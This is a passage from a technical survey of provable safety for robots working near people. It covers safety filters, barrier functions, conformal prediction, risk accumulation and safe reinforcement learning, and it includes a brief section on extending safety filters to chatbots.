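People can also set the boundary in words. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) built a robot that responds to requests such as avoiding an area behind caution tape. A *vision-language model*, which processes images and text together, draws a box around the area in the camera image. The software projects the box onto the floor, adds it to the *failure set* (the states outside the safe set), and recomputes the reachability value, starting from the old value to save time.

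The person's choice of words then moves the boundary. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced a failure set 0.83 times as large as the true one, while "exercise station" produced one about four times too large. Updating the boundary took three seconds in one test, long enough for a robot at the simulation's top speed of 1 m/s to travel 3 m. Forward invariance assumes a fixed set. If someone declares a rug off limits while the robot is standing on it, the robot is immediately in violation, even if it was proven safe for the earlier set.

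*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a single filter trained to enforce many different instructions. In a simulated grasping task with camera images, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76 to 46 per cent of runs, but task success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. The collision rate was also 46 per cent when the filter received the exact positions of all objects, so poor vision was not the only cause of the remaining collisions.

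Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models to judge whether images showed a failure. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4 per cent of failures. Five models detected fewer than 10 per cent, so a filter that relied on their labels would almost never intervene.

Vision-language models may be more useful for predicting what will happen than for judging what is acceptable. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot that had to avoid falling objects. In one scenario, a loose light fixture hangs above a clear floor. The vision-language model estimates when the fixture could come down, a motion model predicts its path, and a statistical method, conformal calibration, adds a margin for error. The safety filter then checks whether the robot could still brake without entering the predicted danger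 area. In one trial, the robot began to brake 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose.

The robot avoided all collisions in 149 of 150 runs (99.3 per cent). A filter that used the same braking manoeuvre but only the current positions of objects did so in 43.3 per cent of runs. Without the calibrated margin, the robot still avoided all collisions in 148 runs, so these runs are weak evidence of how much calibration helps. A robot that stopped and never reached its goal also counted as safe. The safety claim covers only objects on a list fixed in advance, and it assumes that the robot's actions do not affect how they move. The designer therefore still decides which objects matter and how much clearance is enough.

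### From robots to dialogue systems

Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending all-time safety to AI systems that talk to people. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. These needs act as constraints, while values and preferences belong in the objective the system maximises.

Their example is a child who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The reply "take a bowl" is harmless in itself, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. Just as a robot must brake before it reaches the limit, the chatbot must specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child chooses one. The table matches each part of the robot's safety problem to its counterpart in the chatbot's.

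| Part | Robot in the corridor | Dialogue system |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and velocities | The system's internal representation of the conversation and its context |
| Action | Braking or steering | The next reply |
| Human input | Walking | Replying, or acting on the advice |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | A learned model of how the interaction develops |
| Failure set | Gap below half a metre | Internal states in which the system assesses that a critical need may be violated |
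| Emergency manoeuvre | Full braking | A fallback policy concerned only with avoiding harm |

The system plays a game against an imagined adversary who chooses the worst human behaviour within stated bounds. A filter allows a reply only if the fallback policy could still prevent failure afterwards. By Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the system never enters its failure set if it starts in a state the filter classifies as safe and the person's behaviour stays within the bounds.

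The theorem concerns the *inferred* failure set, which can differ from the states in which a person actually comes to harm. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and does not detect how the remark affects the user. The system's internal state could then remain outside the inferred failure set even though the user's need goes unmet.

The proposed equation for computing the value also averages over what the system may observe next. If the next value is 1 with 90 per cent probability and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8, which hides a one-in-ten chance of failure. A worst-case calculation would avoid this but make the system more cautious.

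The paper does not build or test such a filter. As evidence that a model could recognise failures, it shows a few exchanges in which GPT-4 identified household hazards, including possible dangers in the popcorn conversation.

### How far can a learned boundary be trusted?

The main objection to all these methods is that a learned boundary is a statistical estimate. Even a correct proof about the set h_ω(x) ≥ 0 can fail to protect people where h_ω is wrong. An average error rate can understate the problem, because a filter lets the robot go right up to the boundary, where safe and unsafe states are hardest to tell apart.

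One response is to add a margin. SECURE treats near-dangerous states as unsafe, and Nakamura and colleagues set the filter on their real robot to intervene when V falls to 0.3 instead of zero. A margin helps if the boundary is slightly misplaced, but not if the function leaves out the relevant variable. For example, if the function measures only the arm's distance from a person, a larger margin won't stop the arm from tilting a cup over their hand.

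Another reply is calibration, which uses fresh data to estimate the size of the errors. Santos and colleagues recommend it for the output of their vision-language model. But calibration can only measure errors against labels that somebody has supplied, and its estimates hold only if future situations resemble the calibration data. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that, for the foreseeable future, learned systems will probably have only statistical assurances, which don't rule out rare but catastrophic failures.

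People can also review and correct the boundary. Gu and colleagues point out that this takes too much labour in complex applications, and suggest that robots ask for help when they need it. They add that people may give wrong safety signals, sometimes deliberately, and that several people around one robot may have different values.

Yang and colleagues report that SECURE performed well in simulation even when up to half of its labels were wrong. This result is hard to interpret as robustness to human error. The simulated data contained equal numbers of safe and near-dangerous states, and flipping half of the labels at random would leave no information about which states are safe. If the flips were random, the good performance must have had another cause.

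A designer can limit the damage from a bad estimate by keeping the physical limits fixed and letting people only add to them. In Santos and colleagues' method, each instruction enlarges the failure set and never removes the walls and obstacles already in it. A robot that misunderstands an instruction could then cross a rug it was told to avoid, but the limit that keeps it away from walls would remain. However, extra limits can leave the robot with no safe action, for example if an instruction blocks the only way out of a room.

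## Can a guarantee hold when people move unpredictably?

Even with a correct safe set, the robot controls only part of what happens next. The person may walk on, stop or turn back, and the robot must act before it can detect which. A guarantee must therefore hold for every human movement in an assumed range.

Write U_H for that range and F for the rule that gives the next joint state. A set C is *robustly controlled-invariant* if

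for every x in C there is a robot action u_R such that F(x, u_R, u_H) is in C for every u_H in U_H.

The robot has to pick a single action that works whatever the person does. If the condition holds, the robot can choose such an action at every step and never leave C. The set h_stop ≥ 0 from the corridor is an example, with U_H containing all walking speeds up to 1.6 m/s.

### Choosing the range

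The guarantee holds only while people move within the range of motion it assumes. Real people will move outside a range that is too narrow, but widening it too far may leave the robot with no action that satisfies the guarantee.

The assumed limit on how fast people move can come from a safety standard or from recorded movement. Thumm and colleagues follow ISO 13855 and assume that any body part can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. For a small drone that flies near people, *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people move at up to 1 m/s and accelerate at up to 1 m/s². It takes these limits from studies of pedestrians and checks them against AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings. Its speed limit is below the 1.6 m/s that the standard assumes for walking, but the regions it computes also allow for the size of the body, and they covered every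 recorded position.

Hand speed is harder to bound. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) recorded 160,000 hand positions, with an average speed of 0.17 m/s and a maximum of 7.4 m/s. Some of the extremes are probably tracking errors, since the largest recorded acceleration was 26 times that of gravity. Still, a person who swings an arm can easily exceed 2 m/s. Thumm and colleagues removed all such movements from their test data, so their results apply only to people who stay within the limit.

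### SARA shield, step by step

SARA shield is the safety filter for robot arms that Thumm and colleagues build on. In the strict version they use, which forbids contact while the arm is moving, the filter does the following at each check:

1. It reads the positions of the person's joints, which the sensors must supply to within a known error.
2. It takes the next few milliseconds of the motion the robot intends and adds an emergency stop along the same path.
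3. It computes every place that each body part could reach before the robot comes to rest. Each region is a *capsule*, a cylinder with rounded ends, whose radius grows with the time available and the assumed top speed.
4. It encloses the space that each link of the arm will sweep through in capsules too.
5. If no robot capsule touches a human capsule, the robot carries out the step. Otherwise it follows the stop from the last plan that passed.

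The guarantee holds for all time by induction. A robot that starts at rest always has a stopping maneuver that passed the check, either a new one or the previous one. The previous one remains valid because its check covered every permitted movement of the person until the arm comes to rest.

The capsules can become large. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff used an arm whose joints turn at up to 2 radians per second. In an emergency, the joints may brake at 10 rad/s², with a limit on how abruptly the braking can begin. The arm then takes about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 46 cm in that time. If the arm braked as gently as it does in normal motion, it would need 1.1 seconds and the hand could travel 2.3 m, so the arm needs hard braking to work near people.

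### Reinforcement learning behind the shield

Thumm and Althoff trained a policy to control a simulated six-joint arm with this shield in place. Every 0.2 seconds, the policy chose a new target for the joints, at most 0.4 radians from their current positions. The shield checked the motion every 4 milliseconds, or 50 times per choice. The policy's observations included the person's head and wrists. It lost one point for each step until it reached its goal. A collision ended the episode but carried no extra penalty.

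The person was a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and working with a wrench. The researchers shifted the recording by up to 20 cm and one second between episodes. Training lasted 6,000 episodes.

With random goals, the arm had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both versions reached the goal about 65 per cent of the time by the end of training, though the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. About 10 per cent of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary robot, which the definition of safety permits.

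In another experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25 per cent during the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. The shield prevented collisions from ending episodes early, which gave the arm more chance to find a route.

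The absence of collisions follows from the proof, so the experiment mainly tests whether the software implements the proof correctly. Using only one recorded movement makes even that test narrow. The proof also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, which is easier in simulation. Thumm and Althoff refer to an extension that allows for tracking errors.

### What a guarantee assumes

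The SARA shield proof works because a stopped arm counts as safe. The same argument fails for a drone that must stay half a metre from people, since a person can walk up to it while it hovers. Schaefer and colleagues instead compare everywhere the drone could be at a future moment with everywhere the person could be. The two regions may overlap, but if the drone's region lies entirely inside the person's, the drone cannot reach any position that is certain to be clear of the person. Their controller rejects any action that leads to this.

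They state three assumptions:

- *Bounded movement.* The computed regions contain every position the person can reach.
- *Exact model and observation.* The drone moves exactly as its equations predict, and it knows its own state and the person's joint positions without error.
- *Recursive feasibility.* If the controller can find an acceptable action now, it will be able to find one at the next step.

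The first two conditions imply that the drone is clear of the person at the next step. For the drone to remain safe at all times, the third condition must also hold and the drone must start in a safe state.

Recursive feasibility is close to what a proof of invariance would normally have to establish, but it can fail. If a person keeps walking towards the drone in a dead-end corridor with a low ceiling, the drone eventually runs out of room, even if the person never exceeds the permitted speed. Schaefer and colleagues explain that computing a set in which recursive feasibility provably holds would take too long for a drone and a full human body, because the computation time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. They tested the assumption by experiment instead, and the controller found an acceptable action in all their ordinary runs.

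In simulation, *HumanHalo* flew a drone among people whose movements came from 50 recordings and deviated randomly from the drone's forecasts. It kept the drone at least half a metre from them in every run, with one person or two. A standard barrier-function filter did the same in every run with one person and in 98 per cent with two, a difference of one run. In a corridor 2 m wide, the filter kept its distance in 94 per cent of runs and *HumanHalo* in all of them. With no failures in 50 runs, *HumanHalo*'s true failure rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

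In the same corridor, one version of the controller came too close to the person in 16 per cent of runs because its computed regions were too small. It used only a detailed outline of the body, which no longer covers all possible movements late in the prediction. Shortcuts that save computing time can also make the regions too small. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, predict how far a nearby vehicle could advance when its exact dynamics are unknown. Their method is about three times faster than computing the full region, but its predictions fell up to 4.8 per cent short of the full region's edge. A planner that needs a worst-case guarantee would have to add that distance back.

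### From worst cases to predictions

A worst-case region allows for a person lunging at the robot at any moment, even while they are tightening a bolt. Predicting the person's movements can make the region smaller, but the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

The simplest way is to predict the person's next position and model the prediction error with a normal distribution. Because that distribution has no upper limit, no finite margin covers every case. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* therefore covers movements within three standard deviations, or 99.7 per cent of them, and describes the result as forward invariance with at least 99.7 per cent probability. But the robot applies the condition at every time step, so this probability applies only to a single step. If failures were independent, the probability of the condition holding throughout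 1,000 steps would be only 5 per cent.

One bell curve also fits badly when a person has several plausible intentions. Suppose they are equally likely to pass on the left or on the right. *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* points out that a robot that guards only against the likeliest intention cannot reach the required probability, since it ignores half of the cases. Guarding against both to three standard deviations is enough, but can be more cautious than necessary. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Control with Multi-Modal Uncertainty*, divide the protection between them. If the target is 97.5 per cent, three standard deviations for one intention and two for the other are enough:

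0.5 × 99.7% + 0.5 × 95.4% ≈ 97.6%.

When the robot's actuators have limits, Wei and colleagues can guarantee only that, with high probability, a suitable action exists in most states. They tested the method on a simulated Segway, not around people.

### Conformal prediction

All these percentages depend on the assumed distribution being right. *Conformal prediction* avoids this assumption by measuring a predictor's past errors.

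Suppose a robot has predicted a hand's position half a second ahead on 19 occasions. The errors in centimetres, in order of size, were

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16, 24.

We want a circle around the next prediction that contains the hand with 90 per cent probability. If the next case is drawn in the same way as the other 19, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when all 20 are sorted by size. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th error on the list, so a radius of 16 cm is enough. In general, with n past errors and a permitted failure rate ε, the radius is the error at place (1 − ε)(n + 1) on the list, with the place rounded up.

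The method works for any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. But low failure rates require a lot of data, with at least 99 past errors needed for ε = 0.01 and at least 999,999 for ε = 0.000001. The guarantee is an average over situations, so a radius that works 90 per cent of the time overall may work almost always for a person who is standing still and much less often for one who is reaching.

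The requirement that new cases resemble old ones is called *exchangeability*. It means that shuffling the order of all the cases, old and new, must not change their probability. Successive moments of one person's movement do not meet this requirement.

### Three studies with predicted motion

Busellato and colleagues put the predictor's uncertainty into the barrier function. With the sign used here, their function is

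h = d − d_min − σ,

where d is the distance between the robot and the hand, d_min is the required minimum, and σ grows with the uncertainty of a forecast up to one second ahead. They cap σ at d_min, so the margin can at most double.

A real robot arm swept back and forth above a wooden hand that a second arm jerked upwards at up to 1 m/s. A human operator then repeated the movement. The table gives the average number of times per run that the robot intruded by more than 1 cm.

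| Barrier function uses | Wooden hand | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Current hand position only | 43 | 94.3 |
| Forecast | 13.3 | 34.3 |
| Forecast and its uncertainty | 0.2 | 2 |

The improvement is large, but the robot still left the safe set. One reason is that the controller can relax both constraints, for a penalty, when it cannot satisfy them. The forecast intervals were also slightly too narrow. They were meant to contain the hand 99 per cent of the time but contained it 97.6 per cent of the time, so they missed it more than twice as often as intended. Only one operator took part, following a prescribed movement in three runs.

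Gonzales and colleagues use *conformal risk control*, a relative of conformal prediction that limits the average size of an error instead of how often errors occur. Their robot predicts by how much an action will satisfy the barrier condition, subtracts a margin λ, and acts only if the result is still positive. They choose λ from simulated encounters so that the prediction error exceeds λ by no more than a small amount *a* on average.

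An average does not directly limit the chance of a large error, so the proof adds a second margin. If an excess that cannot be negative averages at most a, it is larger than a/p with a probability of at most p. A robot that allows for λ + a/p is therefore safe at the next step with a probability of at least 1 − p. (This leaves out a further term for how far the data depart from exchangeability, which is hard to compute.)

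The second margin, a/p, can be substantial. The experiments used a = 0.01 and aimed for 99 per cent safety, so p would be 0.01 and a/p would be 1. In the simulation, h is the squared distance minus 1 m², so a robot and person standing still would have to be 1.41 m apart instead of 1 m. The algorithm listed by Gonzales and colleagues appears to apply only λ.

Across 500 simulated runs in crowds modelled on real pedestrian movements, the collision rate was 3.0 per cent with the method and 38.8 per cent with an ordinary barrier function. The rate of safety violations fell less, from 81.4 to 53.2 per cent. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99 per cent target, which they attribute to the neural network that estimates λ while the robot moves.

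Thumm and colleagues combine prediction with SARA shield. Cameras track 13 of the person's joints, a neural network predicts their positions at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds, and conformal prediction puts a sphere around each predicted position. The shield uses these spheres instead of the worst-case regions. Each sphere should miss its joint once in 10,000 cases. On test recordings, the spheres missed 1.6 times in 10,000, and the median region had a volume 7.6 times smaller than one that assumes a speed of 2 m/s.

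The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, which may be why the miss rate was above its target. Successive examples also share 49 of their 50 input poses, so 10,000 of them contain far less information than 10,000 separate movements.

### How small risks add up

Each prediction by Thumm and colleagues consists of 130 spheres. By the union bound, a miss rate of 1.6 in 10,000 per sphere means that at most 2.1 per cent of predictions contain a miss. The measured rate was 1.3 per cent. The shield runs 250 times a second, or 900,000 times an hour, so the measured rate would produce about 11,700 faulty predictions an hour.

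Most faulty predictions are harmless because the robot is nowhere near the misplaced joint. The researchers replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot to find out how many are dangerous. Four led to contact while the shield classified the motion as safe. From this they calculated, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that the system has at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁶ that collaborative robots commonly have to meet.

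Using the network's own uncertainty estimate without the conformal step resulted in 24,722 contacts. The corresponding limit was 0.016 dangerous failures per hour, or one every 62 hours.

The low figure depends on the simulated person being in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, someone who works there for the whole hour would face up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, well above the limit. Thumm and colleagues also note that, even with a low failure rate, certification requires backup hardware that their system lacks.

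For a robot that stays close to people, the risk adds up as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million chance per step. If the risk is p at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in N steps is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table applies this formula to an hour of 180,000 steps. The last column instead assumes that violations come in bursts of 50 steps, as they might if a person does something unusual for a second.

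| Risk per step | Expected unsafe steps per hour | Chance of any violation, independent steps | Chance of any violation, bursts of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 18 | Over 99.99% | 30% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0018 | 0.2% | 0.004% |

When failures come in bursts, more hours pass without a violation, but each incident lasts a full second. A designer who does not know how failures cluster can only rely on the union bound. Under that bound, keeping the chance of a violation below 1 per cent per hour requires a risk per step below about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. Conformal prediction alone would need at least 18 million past prediction errors to support a risk that low.

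### Why unbounded noise defeats all-time safety

As noted earlier, a fixed, independent risk at every step makes a violation certain over an unlimited time. The same is true without independence if, from every state in the safe set, noise has a probability of at least q > 0 of pushing the system out within the next N steps. The chance of staying inside for m such periods is then at most (1 − q)^m, which tends to zero as m grows, so the system eventually leaves the set with probability one.

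The argument fails if the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. A robot that drives away from people might face a risk of one in a million at the first step that halves with each later step. Its total risk would then never exceed two in a million. But a robot that has to keep working among people can't reduce its risk by driving away.

Continuous noise makes safety harder to guarantee at the edge of the set. In the usual model, *Brownian motion*, the typical displacement from noise grows with the square root of elapsed time, while the displacement from a control grows in proportion to time. Suppose the robot can retreat at 1 m/s and the noise typically moves it 10 cm in one second. In a millisecond, the robot retreats by 1 mm and the noise moves it by about 3 mm. Over shorter intervals, the noise exceeds the retreat by an even larger factor, so retreating cannot guarantee that a robot at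 the edge stays inside.

The terminology in this field is sometimes loose. Wei and colleagues write that uncertainty requires the safety constraint to hold "almost surely", but they define a chance constraint, which may fail with a small probability.

Unbounded noise is unrealistic, since no hand moves at 100 m/s, and cutting the distribution off at some maximum makes robust invariance possible again. But the designer must then choose a range, as before, and the calculation no longer includes the chance that a person exceeds it.

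### People who react to the robot

A worst-case bound covers any reaction, including stepping aside, freezing or reaching out to touch the arm, as long as the person stays within the speed limit. Statistical bounds are more fragile because a robot's behaviour affects the data. If pedestrians learn that a delivery robot always gives way, they may start to walk straight in front of it, and errors measured in its first week would then be a poor guide to those in its second month.

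*Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* separates uncertainty about how a person moves in a room from uncertainty about how they respond to the robot. A robot can learn how people respond to it only by acting near them, so the paper's method lets it try informative actions with a safety controller in place.

Gonzales and colleagues trained their model of human movement on pedestrians with no robot present. They set the safety margin using encounters with an ordinary barrier controller, then applied it in a more cautious controller, which may lead the robot into different situations. They expect their method to perform worse when conditions shift. A robot that is still learning has this problem continually, because each policy update can change how people behave around it.

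Simulations often leave out how people react to the robot. The person in Thumm and Althoff's experiments replays recorded movements regardless of what the arm does, and so do the people around Schaefer and colleagues' simulated drone. This makes some simulations harder than reality, since most people would avoid walking into a robot. It also leaves out people who deliberately test how the robot responds.

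### Errors in sensing

A robot can allow for bounded measurement error and delay by enlarging the region around each body part. If the measurement error is at most e, the data are ready after a delay τ, and the body part moves no faster than v, the extra radius is e + vτ. The camera system of Thumm and colleagues takes about 66 milliseconds to process an image, and a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in that time.

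Losing data has the same effect as a delay. When Schaefer and colleagues' real drone lost sight of a joint, its software kept enlarging the region around that joint until the joint reappeared. The tracker often dropped out or misjudged distances, which breaks the assumption of exact observation, but the drone completed eight flights of about a minute each without intervention. It followed the person at an average distance of 3.2 m, so the flights provide little evidence of how it would perform near the half-metre limit.

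Thumm and colleagues also check whether an image or movement looks unlike the training data. If it does, the system reuses its previous prediction. This reduced interruptions by 24 per cent, but the calibration does not cover reused predictions.

If the robot fails to detect a person, a margin cannot help because there is no region to enlarge. Thumm and colleagues assume that exactly one person is present throughout and defer the case of people entering or leaving to future work. In Busellato and colleagues' test, the robot tracked only the operator's right hand while delivering an object to the left hand.

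## How is all-time safety enforced while a robot learns?

A robot may go through thousands of policies during training, and most of the early ones are bad at the task. If they are also unsafe, a robot that trains around people may hurt someone before it has learned to avoid them. In their 2023 survey of state-wise safe reinforcement learning, Zhao, He and colleagues therefore distinguish two goals. Let π_1, π_2, …, π_n be the robot's policies in the order in which it learns them. *Safety after convergence* requires only the final policy π_n to satisfy h(x_t) ≥ 0 at every step, while *safety during training* requires every policy in the sequence to do so.

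Safety after convergence can be enough if the robot trains in simulation, where collisions do no harm. This approach requires less prior knowledge, and a robot that is free to visit unsafe states may find a better policy. But these methods usually provide no proof that the final policy is safe. To keep a robot safe from its first step, the designer must know something about which actions are safe before the robot tries any.

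Some methods need only a little of this knowledge at the start. The survey describes a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that starts with a safe policy and a small region where the policy provably keeps the robot. The robot takes measurements inside the region where its model is least certain, improves the model, and enlarges the region when the new data justify it. In simulation, the method learned to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall. It assumes that old measurements stay valid, which is doubtful if people change how they move as they get used to the robot.

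### Correcting each action

Cheng and colleagues let the policy propose any action and correct it before the robot carries it out. In their description of the dynamics, an action u taken in state x leads to the next state

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x).

Here f and g are the engineer's approximate model and d is whatever that model gets wrong. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a function together with its own uncertainty, provides a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for d. The true value lies within k standard deviations of the mean with probability 1 − δ. For k = 2, this is about 95 per cent.

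The safe set has the form h(x) = pᵀx + q ≥ 0. When the policy proposes an action u_RL, the filter looks for the smallest correction a by solving a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

minimise ‖a‖ + Kε

subject to pᵀ[f(x) + g(x)(u_RL + a) + μ(x)] − k|p|ᵀσ(x) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε

and u_min ≤ u_RL + a ≤ u_max.

The left-hand side of the first constraint is a cautious estimate of h at the next step. The constraint is the discrete-time barrier condition, relaxed by the ε introduced earlier, and K is a large penalty on that relaxation (10¹², for example).

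The corridor robot shows how this works. Suppose it is approaching a person who stands still, and its safe set is the speed limit v ≤ d − 0.5 from earlier, so that

h(x) = d − v − 0.5.

At a gap of 2.2 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, h = 0.2. Let a step last 0.1 seconds, let η = 0.1, and let u be the robot's acceleration, so that braking is negative. During the step, the gap shrinks by 0.1v + 0.005u and the speed rises by 0.1u. The next value of h is therefore

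0.2 − 0.15 − 0.105u = 0.05 − 0.105u,

and the condition requires it to be at least 0.18. The policy proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², which would give −0.0025, just outside the set. The condition holds only if u ≤ −1.24, so the smallest correction is a = −1.74, and the robot brakes at 1.24 m/s².

Now suppose the floor slopes, and the Gaussian process estimates that the robot gains an extra 0.01 m/s per step, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. With k = 2, the filter must allow for a gain of 0.05 m/s, so the robot has to brake at 1.71 m/s². If the standard deviation were 0.04 m/s, the robot would have to brake at 2.10 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. The filter would then brake fully and relax the safety constraint by ε = 0.01.

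If the filter never needs to relax the condition anywhere in the safe set, the set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, whatever actions the policy proposes. But two standard deviations give 95 per cent confidence only at a single state, so a designer who wants 95 per cent over a whole run needs a larger k. The Gaussian process has no measurements in the first episode, so safety then depends on the initial uncertainty the designer chose.

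Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length the model overestimated by 40 per cent, and on a five-car task in which the robot had to stay 2 m from its neighbours. With the filter, neither system left its safe set during training. Without it, almost all the car trials had collisions, even late in training. The pendulum's safe set has the same flaw as the corridor's half-metre rule. It limits the angle but not the angular speed, so a pendulum that swings fast enough will leave the set whatever torque the motor applies. The theorem does not cover such a set, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid safe set and that finding one is hard.

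A filter also affects what the robot learns. If the policy outputs an action that would drive the robot into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, an ordinary learning algorithm keeps improving the original action, even though the robot never carried it out. Cheng and colleagues instead add all past corrections to the policy, so that each update starts from what the robot did. A neural network approximates the sum of these corrections, and the quadratic program still checks the result, so errors in the network do not affect safety. In the pendulum task, the last policy needed no corrections.

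The survey lists this method under safety after convergence, although Cheng and colleagues claim safety throughout learning. This classification is hard to justify, because the survey lists another method that also relies on a Gaussian process under safety during training. The two methods do differ in when they collect data. The other method samples the whole state space on a grid before training begins, which gives it an accurate model from the first episode but is impractical when the state has many variables.

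### Safeguards that query a simulator

The quadratic program needs equations for the robot's motion. The *implicit safe set algorithm* of Zhao, He and colleagues needs only a black box, such as a detailed simulator, that returns the next state for any state and action. It uses the safety index s from earlier and accepts an action if

s(x_{t+1}) ≥ min{s(x_t) + b, 0},

where b is a small positive number. A robot inside the set only has to stay inside, while a robot outside must gain at least b per step until it is back.

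If the proposed action fails this test, the algorithm searches for the nearest action that passes:

1. It moves away from the proposed action in several random directions, doubling its stride each time, until it reaches a safe action or the limit of what the motors can do.
2. Between the last unsafe action and the first safe one, it halves the interval repeatedly to locate the boundary.
3. It picks the boundary action closest to the proposal.
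4. If no direction led to a safe action, it tries a grid of actions, making the grid finer until it finds a safe one. It then searches the line between that action and the proposal.

Suppose the corridor robot's policy again proposes 0.5 m/s², and the safe actions are those between −2 and −1.24. With a first stride of 0.5, the search tests 0 and −1, which are both unsafe, and then jumps past the whole safe range to −3, which is harder than the robot can brake. The grid search then finds a safe action, say −2. A new search towards that point tests −0.125, which is unsafe, and −1.375, which is safe. Repeatedly halving the interval between these two leads to about −1.24, the same answer as the quadratic program.

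Zhao, He and colleagues prove that with a suitable index, some action always passes, the search finds one in finite time, and the set is therefore forward invariant. For a robot that acts in steps, the index needs a margin larger than the most the gap can shrink in one step. At 2 m/s and ten steps per second, the margin must exceed 20 cm. They also prove that a robot that starts outside the set reaches it in finite time. This requires an extra rule, because otherwise the robot could circle an obstacle at a constant distance and stay outside forever.

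In Safety Gym, the algorithm had zero safety violations and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods. The proofs are limited to one critical obstacle at a time. They also assume deterministic motion in a plane and treat the robot and obstacles as circles.

Determinism is the hardest of these assumptions to meet around people, because the black box has to predict the next *joint* state, which includes where the person will be. In a simulated benchmark, the simulator can compute this state exactly, but no such simulator exists for a real person, and Zhao, He and colleagues leave uncertain motion to future work. A designer could have the black box return the worst case over a range of human movements, as in the previous section, but would then need a new proof that a safe action always exists.

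### Action spaces that contain only safe choices

A designer can also change what the policy's outputs mean, so that every output corresponds to a safe action. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this with ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*.

The method introduces an extra variable for each constraint, which measures the remaining margin and turns the inequality h ≥ 0 into an equation. The combinations of robot position and extra variable that solve the equation form a surface, and the policy can only choose directions along it. For motion on a straight line, and with one of the extra variables that the paper discusses, the result is easy to work out. If the policy requests an approach at speed r and the person approaches at speed w, the margin changes at the rate

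ḣ = −(r + w)(βh)² / (1 + (βh)²),

where β is a constant that the designer chooses. With β = 10 per metre, the margin shrinks at 96 per cent of the combined speed when it is 50 cm, at half of that speed when it is 10 cm, and at 1 per cent when it is 1 cm. At h = 0 it stops shrinking, so Nagumo's condition holds for any output of the policy. Liu and colleagues finally chose a different variable, which leaves actions almost unchanged far from the limit.

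The formula assumes that the robot knows w exactly, that it can retreat as fast as the person advances, and that it adjusts its motion continuously. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that safety requires "perfect perception" and a controller that follows commands closely.

In one test of ATACOM, a mobile robot with an arm had to deliver a cup of water, held upright, to a table where a person was working. A neural network estimated the distance from points on the robot to the surface of the person's body. In simulation, the person's movements came from a motion-capture recording, so they did not respond to the robot. Over two million training steps, the robot had 9.2 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1. At 30 steps per second, the rate in the team's other arm tasks, that is about one collision every two hours. This is a low rate for a robot that is still learning, but the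 collisions show that the safe set was not forward invariant.

The team then ran 25 trials, with the mapping that restricts the robot's actions still active, in which a real person looked at a phone and reached for objects without paying attention to the robot. There were no collisions, and the robot came no closer to the person than about 18.5 cm. Sugar stood in for the water, and 24 of the 25 trials ended without a spill. Liu and colleagues call this "100% safety", but with 25 trials the true collision rate could still be as high as 11 per cent.

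Tsai and colleagues give the policy a finite list of complete feedback rules for a quadcopter, and the policy chooses only which rule to use at each moment. For the corridor robot, the rules might be to drive at 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the speed that the remaining gap allows. If every rule keeps the same set forward invariant, so does any sequence of them, including a random one.

In simulation, four policies each flew 40 times: the trained policy, two versions that sometimes chose at random, and one that always chose at random. None ever left the safe set. The fully random policy earned a lower reward than the trained policy (−2,353 against −1,873) and changed rules 987 times per flight instead of 27. Since even random choices were safe, the result does not depend on what the policy had learned. With 40 flights, though, each policy could still have a failure rate of up to 7 per cent.

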